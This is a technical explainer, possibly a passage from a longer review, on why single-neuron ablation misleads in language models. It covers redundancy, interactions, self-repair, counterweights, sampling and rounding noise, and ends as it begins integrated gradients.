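In optimal ablation, the best constant for a neuron depends on what the rest of the network is doing, so removing several neurons at once requires a new search over all their constants together. Li and Janson could not use optimal ablation with two existing search methods because they would have needed new constants for every candidate subnetwork.

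## Why can a neuron that matters show little effect when removed alone?

Even with a carefully chosen replacement value, the change in loss also depends on the neurons that stay in place. In network A, removing either neuron alone leaves the loss unchanged because the other one is enough. In trained networks, neurons in later layers also recompute their activations after an ablation, and their new outputs can make up for part of what the ablation removed. A small change in loss may mean that the neuron does little, or that the other neurons can make up for its absence.

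### Interaction between two neurons

Let Δ(i) and Δ(j) be the changes in loss from ablating neurons i and j separately, and Δ(i,j) the change from ablating both at once. Their interaction is

I(i,j) = Δ(i,j) − Δ(i) − Δ(j)

Regrouping the terms gives I = [Δ(i,j) − Δ(j)] − Δ(i). This is the rise in loss from removing i when j is gone, minus the rise from removing i when j is present. If I is positive, neuron i matters more once j is missing, so removing i alone understates how much it can contribute. A negative I means that i matters less without j.

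| Pattern | Δ(i) | Δ(j) | Δ(i,j) | I(i,j) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contributions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Redundancy (network A) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Joint need (network B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Opposing effects | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The last row uses a third toy network, with output 1 − max(h2 − h1, 0) and both activations at 1. Neuron 2 lowers the output, and neuron 1 counteracts it. Removing neuron 1 drops the output to 0, removing neuron 2 changes nothing, and removing both leaves the output at 1. Joint need and opposing effects give the same interaction, so its sign doesn't distinguish them, but the joint effect does. Once neuron 1 is removed, also removing neuron 2 leaves the loss unchanged under joint need but brings it back down under opposing effects.

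Groups of three or more units can have interactions that don't appear in any pair. The three-way interaction is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the three single effects and the three pair interactions, and higher-order interactions are defined the same way. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that the effect of removing a unit after removing a set S equals the unit's effect in the intact model plus the sum of its interactions, of every order, with members of S.

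The same paper proves that measurements on single units in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from a unit that does nothing. For example, consider Network A with a third, disconnected neuron, where all three neurons have an activation of 1. Neurons 2 and 3 then both have a gradient of 0 and an ablation effect of 0. After neuron 1 is removed, removing neuron 2 eliminates the whole output, while removing neuron 3 still has no effect. A score based only on activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network therefore can't rank neuron 2 above neuron 3.

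### The Hydra effect

In network A, the second neuron's activation stays the same when the first is removed. In a transformer, however, later layers can change their output in a way that offsets the damage, which researchers call self-repair. They measure it by comparing a component's direct effect on a logit with its total effect. If the scale of the last normalising step stays fixed, each logit is a sum of terms, one for each attention head and MLP layer, and a component's direct effect is its own term. Its total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and let all later layers respond.

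McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the effect of ablating a layer with the layer's direct effect on the output in a 7-billion-parameter language model of the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and tracked the logit of the token the intact model considered most likely. They ablated whole attention layers and whole MLP layers at the last token, using values from 15 other prompts. Ablation removes both a layer's direct effect and its input to later layers, so they expected it to lower the logit by at least as much as the direct effect, but for most prompts and layers the drop was smaller.

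Two kinds of response explained the gap. First, when one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer sometimes contributed much more than before. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 sharply increased the contribution of attention layer 20. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Second, late MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's logit lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was ablated, so the logit fell less than it otherwise would have.

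In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit between the removed layer's direct effect and the later layers' response explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of that response came from MLP layers. Compensation was weaker in the early layers, which had large total effects but hardly any direct effect, and in the last layers, which had few later layers to respond.

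Earlier work on GPT-2 small had suggested that dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network, produced backup heads. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model showed compensation despite being trained without dropout. They conjectured that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would reward robustness, but they did not test this. They also warned that a small ablation effect does not mean a component is unimportant, since a model may be more likely to compensate for the loss of its more important components.

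### Two mechanisms behind self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. In Pythia-1B they resampled each head's output over a million tokens of the text the model had trained on, and they repeated the test in several other model families. They defined

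self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model predicted better without the head. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the direct effect had no clear correlation with the change in logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

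The first is the final normalising step, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its size. A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The normalising step then divides by a smaller number S′, which enlarges everything that remains. If no other component responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

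Suppose the original logit is 15, removing the neuron reduces its direct effect from 0.5 to 0, and the stream shrinks so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the drop that removing the neuron would otherwise cause, even though no later component behaves differently.

The size of this effect depends on the replacement value. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, among the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, S′ was smaller than S for 91% with resampled values, 99% with means and 100% with zeros. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been promoting it. Across models, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough guide because they had to limit each token's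 share to 0–100% to keep extreme ratios from dominating.

In the second mechanism, small sets of neurons in the last MLP layer stop erasing an earlier component's output when that component is removed. Suppose a head adds x to the correct logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7x. If the head is ablated, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. If the neuron is removed first, ablating the head lowers the logit by the full x. Counting a fall in the logit as damage, the interaction between the two ablations is +0.7x. Redundancy also produces a positive interaction, but here the neuron counteracts the head and could never replace it.

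In over 40% of cases in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Which neurons compensated depended on the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the layer's neurons change their contributions slightly in both directions, and that most of these changes cancel out.

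Some self-repair may be a side effect of pushing the model into states it never reaches on real text. Another possibility is that each layer acts to reduce the error remaining in the prediction, so a later head would do a task that an earlier head had left undone. Heads known as backups in one task do the same work as the primary heads on other texts, which supports this idea, but heads that carry out some basic copying operations don't seem to have backups, which counts against it.

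### Standing counterweights

The 2023 and 2024 experiments removed layers and heads, and neurons appeared only among the parts that responded to the removal. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) intervened on single MLP neurons in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters while the models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict.

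Ahmad and colleagues changed the core's activation in graded steps, from its value on a true statement to its value on a matching false one, or the reverse. The dose λ is +1 at the original value, 0 halfway and −1 at the other statement's value. At each dose they measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on after damage would show no response until some threshold, then a rise. The contributions instead followed straight lines:

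contribution = own part + γ × λ

Ahmad and colleagues found a slope γ reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 units, and it was negative in 52 of those. A unit with a negative slope, which they call a counterweight, counteracts the core in the intact model, and this effect weakens in proportion to the core's signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

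On this account, an ablation reveals opposition that was already present, and no backup component needs to activate. The finding extends what Rushing and Nanda saw in their erasing neurons, and it applies to seven of the ten attention heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 small. It doesn't establish that counterweights explain self-repair in general, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one narrow task and chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Their lines describe averages over prompts, so the responses could still be as noisy on individual tokens as Rushing and Nanda reported.

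Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in these experiments, far below the earlier 30%. The choice of metric may account for part of the gap. Ahmad and colleagues measured the difference between two logits, and a 2% rescaling adds only 0.06 to a difference of 3, compared with 0.30 to a single logit of 15.

Other recent experiments found both kinds of response. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt, one at a time. The backup response grew with each removal, while the heads that suppress copying did so less and less, until almost no suppression was left. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested whether compensation in an image model is only a reaction to a large disturbance. It compared the real ablations with disturbances of the same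 size and position that were unrelated to what the removed block had computed. The compensation depended on the block's content and not on the size of the disturbance, which is evidence against explaining all self-repair as a side effect.

### Removing every combination

The most direct way to find dependence that single-neuron removal misses is to remove every subset of a small group. Qin and colleagues did this for the four critical neurons they found in each of two small Llama models. Testing every subset shows whether any one neuron causes the collapse by itself, which the fixed-order masking in the 70-billion-parameter model does not show.

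| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

No single neuron was responsible for the collapse in either model. Relative to the intact models, perplexity rose by a factor of about 88,000 in the smaller model and 29,000 in the larger one. These are increases of roughly five and four and a half orders of magnitude, though Qin and colleagues describe the rise as five to six.

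In the 1B model, removing all four neurons together raises the loss, converted from perplexity, by 11.39. The four single effects account for 0.09 of this rise, the six pair interactions for 0.18 and the four three-way interactions for 0.49. The remaining 10.63 comes from the four-way interaction, so a researcher who had tested every neuron, pair and triple would have predicted a rise of less than 0.8.

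Qin and colleagues' figures fit redundancy better than their own interpretation, which is cooperation, where each neuron's function depends on the others. If the neurons depended on one another, removing any one would disable the group, as in network B. Instead, the models keep working, though somewhat worse, as long as any one of the four remains.

It is less clear what the four units supply. Qin and colleagues locate them in the down-projection, the step that returns an MLP layer's result to the stream, so they may be coordinates of the layer's output instead of hidden neurons. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with seven such units, halving their activations raised perplexity from 5.5 to 6.1, reversing their signs raised it to 26, and setting them to zero raised it to 3.9 million. Reversing an activation changes it twice as much as zeroing it but did far less damage, so the later layers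 seem to depend more on the activations being large, whether positive or negative, than on their exact values. This resembles the nearly constant massive activations that can be replaced with their means without much harm. Mean ablation would show whether the same replacement prevents the collapse here.

For *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched ten million prompts for ordinary MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They then tested all subsets of groups of these neurons. One group, published in November 2026, has six neurons in six different layers and promotes words that begin with a vowel when the preceding word is "an". Zeroing all six in the otherwise intact model changed the prediction by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons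 left most predictions nearly unchanged.

To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues zeroed all other MLP neurons in those layers, apart from four that influence predictions on a large share of prompts. They then tested all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts. With all six in place, the mean divergence from the original prediction was 0.06, and removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07. With none of the six, it was 4.56. Restoring only a neuron in layer 14 reduced it to 0.68, so that neuron looks like the most important when restored alone but unnecessary when removed alone. Removing it together with a neuron in layer 5 raised the divergence to 0.65, and also removing a third neuron raised it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues compare the group to redundant voting because its members make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another.

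The same test gave the opposite result for a group of seven neurons that helps copy names from earlier in a text. Removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating neurons one at a time would have identified this neuron but missed all six in the vowel group. Because the other MLP neurons in the tested layers were inactive, both results measure redundancy only within each group. In the intact model, neurons outside the group could also compensate for a removed neuron.

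### When a second lesion restores performance

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a clear case of opposing effects in a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network has 12 inputs and six output neurons, one per action. An evolutionary algorithm shaped its wiring and weights together. The network scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. Fakhar and Hilgetag removed each neuron and connection one at a time, then combinations drawn from 1,000 random orders.

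Neuron 0, whose action is to do nothing, seemed unimportant when removed alone. But cutting its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection in the network. Removing the neuron also removes that connection and ten others, yet it did less harm than cutting that connection alone.

This happens because the connection from neuron 0 to itself inhibits it, while an input labelled −4 excites it. Without the inhibition, the input drives neuron 0 until it outcompetes the other actions, and the player freezes. Cutting the input alone does nothing, because the inhibition was already counteracting it. Cutting both restores normal play. In the notation used for neurons, cutting the self-connection has a large Δ, cutting the input has a Δ near zero, and cutting both has a joint Δ near zero, so their interaction is strongly negative. Neuroscientists call this pattern the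 Sprague effect, in which a second brain lesion reverses the deficit from a first.

When Fakhar and Hilgetag averaged each neuron's effect over many combinations of lesions, which estimates its Shapley value, neuron 0 ranked first. They conclude that single lesions give biased results. The single lesion correctly showed that the network plays about as well without neuron 0, but it didn't reveal the mechanism because it removed both a harmful input and what counteracts it. Ablating one neuron removes all its connections at once, and their effects can cancel.

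This network's weights stayed fixed, so opposing effects can arise without any learning or adaptation after the lesion. The network is tiny and has feedback loops, unlike the MLP layers of a transformer, so we can't infer from it how common such cases are in language models.

### Are effects usually close to additive?

These examples may be exceptions, and effects in large models may mostly add up. The second study by Yavuz gives the best evidence for this. It used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the first-step question, which asks for the main character. The answer flipped when the model came to prefer Simba to Scar.

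Replacing all 12 activations flipped the answer in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never flipped the answer. Yavuz then measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for every question and compared each effect with the sum of the members' single effects.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
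|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the additive fit | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Subset effect as a share of the sum (slope) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pairs with an interaction above the threshold | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |
| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The last row is consistent with the first, because single effects that simply add up can still give several separate ways to flip the answer. In many questions, two subsets with no neuron in common each flipped it, and this can happen without redundancy or any other interaction between neurons. If the model favours Scar by 2.5 logits and removing each of the 12 neurons takes 1 logit off that margin, removing any three will flip the answer, and the group contains four separate sets of three. Yavuz's data fit this explanation. Such pairs of subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped questions where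 the original margin was below 4 logits, and in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger, although Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

Judging by the slopes, removing a subset of these neurons together typically had about 20% less effect than the sum of their single effects. This is a negative interaction on average, the opposite of what hidden backups would produce. Few individual pairs stood out because the threshold for counting an interaction was at least three times the measurement noise. That noise reached 0.5 logits in some cases, so some interactions of more than a logit would not have counted. Smaller interactions can also add up. A group of 12 neurons has 66 pairs, so an undetectable interaction of −0.05 logits in each pair would reduce the joint effect by 3.3 logits.

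We can infer little about neurons with no visible effect from the near-additivity among these neurons. Yavuz chose six of the 12 for their measured single effects and the other six by a gradient estimate. A fully redundant neuron can score zero on both, as network A illustrates, so this selection would exclude the neurons whose importance single ablation misses. Yavuz notes that it may also miss neurons that matter only in combination. The evidence supports adding up single effects within a group like this one, after checking the fit, but not discarding a neuron because its single effect is zero.

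Testing every combination of neurons in a whole model is infeasible. A model with 524,000 neurons has about 137 billion pairs, and the Llama collapse appeared only when four units were missing at once. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a search that needs fewer runs when researchers already know one important set. They remove that set, ablate each remaining candidate in turn, and rank the candidates by how much their effects grow once the set is gone. This takes two runs per candidate and captures interactions of every order with the known set.

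The method worked well for attention heads in GPT-2 small. Removing three heads that supply the correct name lowered the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Ranking heads by how much their effects grew after the three were removed identified the backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Single zero ablation scored 0.603. When other sets of three heads were removed that did similar damage, the score was only about 0.40, so the ranking depended on which heads were missing and not just on how badly the model was damaged. For neurons, the search would still need a known set to start from, and it would miss a neuron whose partners nobody has identified.

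## Can the effect of one neuron be measured above the noise?

Backup components and counterweights can make a neuron's true effect on the loss small. The measured effect can also be wrong, because researchers average it over a limited sample of tokens and computers round the numbers they calculate with. In a large model, either error can be larger than the effect of a typical neuron.

### Rare effects and sample size

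Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 1 nat (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) on one token in 10,000 and has no effect on the rest. The average increase is 0.0001 nats, the same as for a neuron whose removal raises the loss by 0.0001 nats on every token. A test on 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing no affected token, in which case the first neuron appears to do nothing. A researcher needs about 30,000 tokens for a 95% chance of including at least one affected token.

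More generally, let s be the standard deviation, across tokens, of the difference between the ablated and the intact loss. With n independent tokens, the average difference has a standard error of s/√n. Detecting an average effect m at two standard errors therefore takes

n = (2s/m)²

With s = 0.01 and m = 0.00001, n is 2,000², or 4 million tokens. The neuron with the rare effect also has an s of about 0.01, but its average effect is ten times larger, so 40,000 tokens are enough.

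These figures are minimums. A neuron whose true effect equals two standard errors passes the threshold only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 8 million tokens. Neighbouring tokens also share a topic and context, so 1,000 tokens from one passage may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent tokens. Testing every neuron in a model requires a stricter threshold, because among 250,000 neurons with no effect, about 11,000 would exceed two standard errors by chance. A threshold of 5.2 standard errors keeps the chance of any false positive near 5%, but it takes 27 million tokens per neuron.

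The calculation also assumes that both runs use the same tokens. Losses on different tokens can differ by several nats, and comparing the two runs token by token removes that variation. If a researcher used separate text for each run and the loss had a standard deviation of 3 nats, the same test would need 720 billion tokens per run.

### Choosing which tokens to score

Scoring only the tokens a neuron might affect takes less work than collecting more text. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, mean-ablated single neurons in the last MLP layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models, using a sample of about 25,000 tokens. On rare tokens, about 1% of the neurons had clearly more influence than the trend among the others predicted. No such group appeared on common tokens. Ordinary text consists mostly of common tokens, so averaging over it could hide the influence of these neurons.

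Liu and colleagues averaged the absolute change in loss on each token, so increases and decreases could not cancel. This detects neurons that lower the loss on some tokens and raise it on others, but it also prevents noise from averaging out. If a neuron has no effect and the measurements contain normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, its score settles near 0.8s instead of zero, even with many tokens. An absolute score has to exceed that level to count as an effect.

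Scoring the wrong tokens can do practical damage. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) studied four models that solve grade-school math problems by writing out their reasoning before the answer. Mishra mean-ablated each attention head, measured the rise in loss on either the reasoning tokens or the final answer, and pruned the heads with the lowest scores. In the two models with 1.5 billion parameters, Mishra removed 40 or 44 of 336 heads.

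| 1.5B model | Loss on answer tokens | Accuracy lost by scoring answers instead of reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.00065 | 27.6 points | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.00020 | 32.2 points | 26.4 to 38.6 |

According to Mishra, the model has usually stated its answer by the end of its reasoning, so repeating it is trivial and hardly any ablation changes the loss. In the DeepSeek model, one head accounted for 97% of the total importance score, so the order of the other 335 was close to arbitrary. But this is only part of the explanation. As a control, Mishra deleted the reasoning from the prompt before scoring the answer, which raised the answer's loss to about 1.5 or more. Although the answer was no longer trivial, pruning by those scores reduced accuracy just as much, by 27.6 and 35.9 points. The heads needed to answer without reasoning are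 apparently not the ones needed to reason well.

The result is weaker for the two 7-billion-parameter models, which Mishra tested with three random samples of calibration data instead of five. Scoring answers led to a loss of 20.5 points in one model and a gain of 1.1 in the other, and both intervals include zero.

### Rounding error and sham perturbations

Language models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, often in a format called bfloat16. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which becomes exactly 1. The order of addition also affects the result. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives 1, because each step rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. So two changes that each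 vanish alone can have a visible effect together, even if the neurons don't interact.

Between 8 and 16, neighbouring representable values are 0.0625 apart. An ablation that lowers a logit near 15 by 0.01 will usually leave the stored value unchanged and occasionally lower it by 0.0625. If the logits vary enough from token to token, this drop happens about 16% of the time, and the average change is still 0.01. Rounding therefore makes individual readings coarse but doesn't necessarily bias their average. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) correspondingly assumes in its analysis that the hardware rounds to the nearest value, so errors in the two directions balance if the discarded digits are effectively random.

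They traced most of the error to the points where an operation calculates in 32 bits and then rounds its result to 16 bits for the next operation. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the squared error grew exponentially with depth. A meaningless change to one activation can therefore alter many later roundings and move the loss slightly in either direction. Changing the type of processor, or the number of prompts processed together, can do the same. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs on the same question gave one next word a probability of 49.75% and 46.64% respectively, a difference in loss of 0.06 nats. The intact and ablated runs need identical settings, or such differences will be included in the measured effect.

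A sham perturbation estimates how much of a measured change in loss is numerical noise. The researcher changes the activation by about the size of a rounding error, runs the rest of the network, and records the change in loss as in a real ablation. The typical size of this change is the measurement floor. A single ablation result below the floor can't be distinguished from numerical noise.

### Mishra's test of single neurons

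Mishra applied this test to the DeepSeek model, which has 250,880 MLP neurons and ran in bfloat16. The sham perturbations gave a floor of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ nats. The median effect of a single neuron on the loss of the reasoning tokens was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, about a quarter of the floor.

Mishra also measured split-half reliability by dividing the calibration text into two halves, scoring the same neurons on each, and calculating the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means both halves rank the neurons identically, and 0 means the two rankings are uncorrelated. Mishra repeated this with groups of neurons ablated together.

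| Neurons per group | Split-half correlation | Expected if only the signal grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −0.366 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.367 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.78 |

The correlation stayed above 0.8 for larger groups. Mishra concludes that importance becomes reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons, and that attributing it to single neurons is ill-posed.

The last column comes from a simple model in which nothing special happens at 100. Suppose the neurons have small, independent effects that add up, with variance V across neurons, and every reading contains noise of variance N, whatever the group size. A group of G neurons then has a reliability of

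GV / (GV + N)

Setting this to 0.781 at G = 100 gives the other values in the column. The match is loose, and the negative correlation for groups of three doesn't fit at all, possibly because Mishra tested few groups of that size. But we would expect the general rise if single neurons had real effects and the amount of noise were fixed.

This model requires the noise to stay the same size as the group grows. Sampling error would normally grow with the group's effect, so larger groups would be no more reliable than single neurons. The rise in reliability with group size therefore points to rounding, as does Mishra's comparison with the floor. Rounding error can be reduced, and under the same model, cutting the noise to a tenth of its size would make single neurons as reliable as groups of 100 are now. Numbers in 32-bit arithmetic have 16 more bits of precision than bfloat16 numbers, so repeating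 the test in 32 bits would show whether the limit comes from the arithmetic or from the neurons.

### Is single-neuron attribution ill-posed?

Once a researcher has fixed the inputs, the replacement value and the metric, a neuron's effect is a definite number, and the researcher can measure it more precisely by using better arithmetic or more text. Mishra argues that the problem doesn't depend on the estimator, because the effect itself lies below the noise floor, but that floor depends on the experiment.

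Even if the median is below the floor, the strongest neurons could still have measurable effects. Suppose a fraction f of neurons ranks reliably at the top in both halves, and all the others are pure noise. The rank correlation over all neurons is then about 3f(1 − f). For f = 0.02 this is 0.059, the value Mishra found, so the result is compatible with about 5,000 neurons in this model having clearly measurable effects. The result doesn't show that such neurons exist, since a correlation of 0.059 could also be due to chance.

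Two other results in the paper suggest that some do. Ablating the 1% of neurons with the highest importance scores, about 2,500 of them, raised the loss on reasoning tokens by 0.70, while ablating random groups raised it by 0.007 to 0.085. If the scores were only noise, they could not have picked out such a damaging group. The average increase is 0.00028 per neuron, nearly three times the floor, although joint effects need not divide equally. Mishra also compared a gradient estimate of single-neuron effects with true ablation and found a rank correlation of 0.65. No estimate could match the ablation readings that well if they were almost entirely rounding noise, although Mishra treats this result as a failed check. The neurons in this comparison came from all parts of the ranking, so strong ones were probably better represented than in a random sample.

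Mishra also argues that the effects of single neurons cancel. In 50 groups of 100 neurons, the sum of the members' separate effects was negative every time, but ablating the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases. The group effect was typically about a tenth as large as the sum. However, the sum already includes any cancellation between members. A joint effect above the sum is a positive interaction, as in network A, so it doesn't follow that the result shows cancellation and "not mere redundancy", as Mishra concludes.

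Rounding could produce the same pattern without any interaction. Every separate effect is a difference from the same intact run. If e₀ is the error in the intact loss and eᵢ the error in the run without neuron i, then

sum of 100 measured effects = sum of 100 true effects + (e₁ + … + e₁₀₀) − 100e₀

The errors eᵢ partly cancel if they are independent, but e₀ enters the sum 100 times with the same sign. An error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ in the intact run, a quarter of the floor, would shift every group's sum by −0.0024, while the measured effect of the whole group would contain it only once. Unbiased rounding doesn't prevent this, because every comparison reuses the same intact run and so the same error. Sums of readings below the floor can reveal a real pattern only if their errors are independent. Subtracting the average sham reading, or using intact runs with different rounding, would test for a shared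 error.

It is unclear whether this happened, because the paper describes its method in two ways. The section on neurons describes ablating them, but the limitations say that neuron scores came from attribution patching, which uses gradients. A gradient estimate doesn't subtract two losses, so it avoids the shared error. But it ignores how the gradient changes as the activation moves, and that alone could give a sum the wrong sign. Neither method establishes that the true effects cancel.

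Mishra also scores neurons by their importance specific to reasoning, defined as importance for reasoning minus importance for matched text without reasoning. Ablating the top 1% of neurons by this score raised the loss by 0.42, compared with 0.70 when neurons were ranked without the subtraction. For attention heads, the specific ranking differed from the uncorrected one about as much as it differed between halves of the data, so the subtraction added mostly noise.

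These results suggest that single ablations in bfloat16 on a calibration set of 128 solved problems don't reliably rank ordinary neurons. The results come from one model and one kind of task, and they don't rule out reliable measurements for the strongest neurons or with more precise arithmetic.

### Effects that change from input to input

A neuron's average effect can be below the noise floor even when its effect on chosen inputs is well above it. Gurnee and colleagues ablated one French neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which raised the loss on French text by 0.2%. If that loss was 2 nats, the effect was 0.004 nats, forty times Mishra's floor. In a sample with 1% French text, the average effect would be 0.00004 nats, below the floor. Gurnee and colleagues warn that random samples will probably miss sufficiently rare features, and that finding them requires looking at a neuron's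 strongest activations in kinds of text where nobody expects those features.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that the important neurons overlap little between inputs. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers selected the 10% of components with the highest gradient-based scores. They then measured how much of each example's set recurred in at least half of the examples, and the median was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks but only 3.9% for single neurons. Even so, ablating the few recurring neurons did much more damage than ablating the same number of random ones, and it hurt the task on which they were identified more than other tasks.

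Some of that low overlap may come from noise in the scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's importance as an average estimated from a sample of inputs. They measured the exact effects of edges, the connections between components, in GPT-2 small. An edge's effect typically varied across inputs by about half its mean. Gradient estimates of these effects varied by more than their mean, so the approximation added noise. Edges are still far easier to measure than the neuron in the 4-million-token example, whose effect varies by 1,000 times its mean.

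Small errors in the scores can change which components a researcher selects. Méloux and colleagues resampled their data 100 times, with replacement, and searched for the important edges each time. On average, two searches shared 56% of all the edges that either one found. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting this overlap and tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a result stable.

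More data doesn't help if the average combines different mechanisms. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for the edges that GPT-2 small uses to match a verb to its subject. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, and the edges found for one group hardly overlapped with those for the other. A component that matters for only one pattern gets a lower score when averaged over all of them, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of that lower score more precise.

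Neuron scores can be useful even when the sample is small, if the inputs are all of one narrow kind. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They tested the highest-scoring neurons on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost completely when all other MLP neurons were set to their mean activations. Ablating those 200 removed nearly all of the preference. The test measured their joint effect, so it doesn't give a reliable measure of each neuron's effect, but scores that were mostly noise would not have selected a set that worked on new sentences.

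Using new sentences, as Arora and colleagues did, also matters when measuring single neurons. If a researcher picks the tokens with the largest changes in loss and reports the average over those same tokens, even pure noise will look like a strong effect. The researcher can avoid this by choosing inputs by the neuron's activation, or by finding them in one body of text and measuring the effect in another. This can also save a great deal of computation, because random text may contain very few tokens that the neuron affects. For the neuron whose ablation changes the loss by 1 nat on one token in 10,000, the 40,000 random tokens needed to detect the effect include only about four affected tokens.

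## What do integrated gradients and conductance compute for a hidden neuron?

Ablation requires a separate run for each neuron and subtracts two nearly equal losses. Gradients avoid both problems, because one backward pass gives the rate at which the output changes with each neuron's activation. Multiplying a neuron's gradient by its activation gives a quick estimate of its contribution. But the estimate fails under saturation, as in network A, where the output no longer responds to neurons that helped produce it.

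*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays there. If the input is 2 and the baseline is 0, x must account for the whole difference of 1 in the output, yet the gradient at 2 is zero. The paper's solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients at all points between the baseline and the input. This method scores a network's inputs, and conductance extends it to hidden neurons.

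### Integrated gradients for inputs

Let F(x) be the number a researcher wants to explain, such as a logit or the loss. Let x be the actual input and x′ the baseline input. All the input's coordinates move together in a straight line, so at a fraction α of the way the network receives x′ + α(x − x′). The score of coordinate i is

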